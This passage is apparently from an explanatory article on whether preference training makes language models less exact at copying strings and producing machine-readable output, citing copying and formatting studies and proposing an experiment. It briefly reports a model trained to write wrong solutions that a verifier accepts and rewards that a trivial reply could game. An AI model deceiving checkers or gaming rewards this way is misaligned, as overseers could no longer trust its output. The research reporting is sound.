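All three models had already been through post-training, so the table can't show the effect of preference training. Much of the improvement on contracts probably came from learning where each clause should end and which JSON the test expected. The random strings leave less room for such misunderstandings, so Ministral's jump from 42.8% to 98% on them suggests that the released model had most of the necessary ability but didn't use it reliably.

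Some errors were tiny. In one key, the model changed a capital P to lowercase. In another case, it copied only the first sentence of a passage from a paper. The researchers also built CopyGen, an addition to the decoding loop. When the latest output matches part of the source, CopyGen proposes the text that comes next in the source and accepts tokens until one falls below a learned threshold. This raised the average score of the released models from 51.9% to 70.3% and made them about 15 times faster.

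If the program already has the string, a developer can avoid the problem by having the model write a short placeholder and letting software insert the real value. But the model still has to copy the placeholder. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) tested tools that replace private details with placeholders, send the document to a model and restore the details afterwards. One tool's strict parser failed to restore 99 of the 101 placeholders that models had altered in one test set, and all 29 in another. In a few cases, Gemma 4 12B added words to a placeholder and wrote, for example, `[RECIPIENT_ADDRESS_1]`. The hypothesis predicts this kind of error, since a person would find the longer placeholder clearer but the program couldn't match it to an address.

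Other studies have found similar improvements that nobody asked for:

- **Spelling.** Models that transcribe images tend to correct misspelt words, according to *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026). For Qwen3-VL 4B, scrambled words added 2.04 percentage points to the error rate. An instruction not to correct anything cut this to 1.07 points, but errors on clean text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.
- **Deliberate mistakes.** One task in *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against a model's habits, asks for typos in six adjectives and no other changes. The model in the published example made only some of them.
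- **Rounding.** In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of compressed models, an early version of the test contained averages such as 7.76. Models that rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place then got the final string wrong. This affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures.

These errors fit the hypothesis, but pretraining alone could also explain them. Correct spelling and round numbers are common in pretraining text, so a base model might make the same changes.

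Some copying errors have a different cause. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy strings of two repeated symbols and lists of 200 to 500 numbers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many of them. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs, and it also fell as the strings became more repetitive.

The researchers' explanation is that models copy partly by matching the surrounding text. Suppose a model has to copy `0110111` and has written `011`. That sequence occurs twice in the original, followed first by 0 and then by 1, so the model can easily continue from the wrong place. Copying by position would avoid this confusion, but it is hard to learn because the distance between each token and its copy depends on the string's length. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with standard relative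 positions can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols.

Small models that the researchers trained only to copy, without human preferences, also failed on strings longer than those in training. A new scheme that gives each token a row and a column largely fixed this, because a token and its copy then share a column. One-layer models with the scheme copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length. So at least for repetitive text, a good part of the failure comes from the model's design.

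*ParaPO* (2025) reports that post-training makes models reproduce less of their training data word for word. This is copying from memory, which developers often want to reduce. The finding doesn't show that models have become worse at copying from a prompt.

### Training for people and programs together

Current products suggest that a model can learn to write Markdown in a chat and bare JSON for a program. Recent closed models lose little or no accuracy with simple JSON formats, and GPT-5 left Markdown out of API replies by default.

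Training against a schema checker compares several replies to the same prompt, as *GrammarRL* does, but a program sets the reward by checking each reply against the schema. If two of four replies have a code fence, those two get 0 and the two without a fence get 1, so training favours replies without one.

The reward also has to depend on the content. Otherwise `{"total": 0}` would earn full marks for every invoice. If valid format and correct content each earned a point, that reply would still get half marks. Multiplying the two scores gives it zero, but a model that rarely gets both right would then have few successes to learn from.

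Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) report in *FMBench* that an earlier method, ReFF, used format checkers as rewards and improved compliance without lowering content quality. Their own results are less convincing. They trained models to reorganise documents in Markdown, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. Qwen3 8B's content score rose from 0.935 to 0.951, but its structure score rose only from 0.970 to 0.971.

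The reward partly explains this. Another model summarised the output and the correct document, and software compared the meanings of the two summaries, which a missing code fence would hardly affect. For OpenPangu 1B, adding reinforcement learning after training on examples lowered the content score from 0.960 to 0.948 and left the structure score unchanged. Wang and colleagues recommend replacing this reward with checks that software can run, such as whether every code fence is closed and every table row has the same number of columns.

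### When the text suits the checker but not the reader

Conversely, machine-checked rewards can make output less clear to human readers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports that training a model only to get the right answer to school maths problems made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time to check them made nearly twice as many mistakes as with solutions from less heavily trained models.

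To fix this, the researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions. They trained the larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and, in a separate role, wrong ones that it would also accept. They alternated between training the two models. The correct solutions became easier for people to check, but the larger model gained only about half as much accuracy as when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

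DeepSeek met the same problem on a larger scale with R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. It trained the model directly from a base model, with automatic rewards for correct answers and for following a simple layout. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages, and its answers often lacked Markdown. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for staying in one language, though that reward slightly lowered accuracy. R1-Zero is also some evidence that the Markdown in chat answers depends heavily on post-training, since its base model was trained on plenty of web text.

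The problem hasn't disappeared. OpenAI warns of grammar and spacing errors in messages between GPT-6 agents. These messages work for another model but are unpleasant for a person to read, though OpenAI doesn't attribute the errors to machine-checked rewards.

Training improves only the qualities that the reward measures. A rater who skims an invoice summary won't notice a changed digit in a 20-character reference number, and an unreadable explanation will pass a program that checks only the total. When output is meant for both a program and a person, such as a JSON object with a note for a human reader, the developer needs to check both parts.

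### An experiment to settle the question

The cleanest test would start with one base model and fine-tune it on a neutral set of example answers. The researchers would then make three versions:

- one with no further training
- one with ordinary preference training
- one with the same preference training, but with a reward model corrected for formatting bias

If only the ordinary version became less exact, the formatting bias would be the likely cause. If both preference-trained versions did, the cause would more likely be another preference or a general effect of training, as the IFEval result with RLOO suggests.

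Each version would get the same tasks under three conditions: told that a program will read the reply, told that a person will, or told nothing about the recipient. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) provides a suitable copying test, with strings of 30 to 3,000 characters that are random, partly repetitive or all one letter. The repetitive strings would show how many failures come from the model's design, since design failures should occur with or without preference training. The researchers should add items that people tend to tidy up, such as misspelt names, trailing spaces, curly quotes and the final zero in 1249.50. They should also ask for JSON objects and shell commands.

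The prompt's layout has to stay the same throughout. In a tiny test in *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026), a small model repeated a supplied text exactly in all nine trials when the text followed a marker line, but in none when it was in quotation marks or a JSON field.

Every reply needs two scores, one for the whole output and one after software has removed any preamble or code fence. Together with the three prompts, they would separate the possible outcomes:

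| Change after preference training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less exact only when the prompt doesn't mention a program | The model has learned to assume a human reader, and stating the recipient fixes it |
| Less exact even when the prompt mentions a program, but only before cleaning | The model still adds a preamble or fence, but the content is intact |
| Less exact even when the prompt mentions a program, and after cleaning | Preference training has damaged exactness itself |
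| No change | The hypothesis is wrong for this model and this preference data |

The test also has to be large. *Copying Under Repetition* uses 50 trials for each length and type of string. If two models each get about half of those right, the standard error of the difference between them is 10 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 trials per condition, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Researchers should also repeat the training a few times, because two runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models.

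A cheaper first step would be to run the exactness tests on Tulu 3, an open family of models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 has published versions from before and after preference training, so anyone with a suitable GPU could compare them. However, Tulu 3's preference data includes examples about following precise instructions, so a good result wouldn't rule out that training on ordinary chat preferences makes output less exact.
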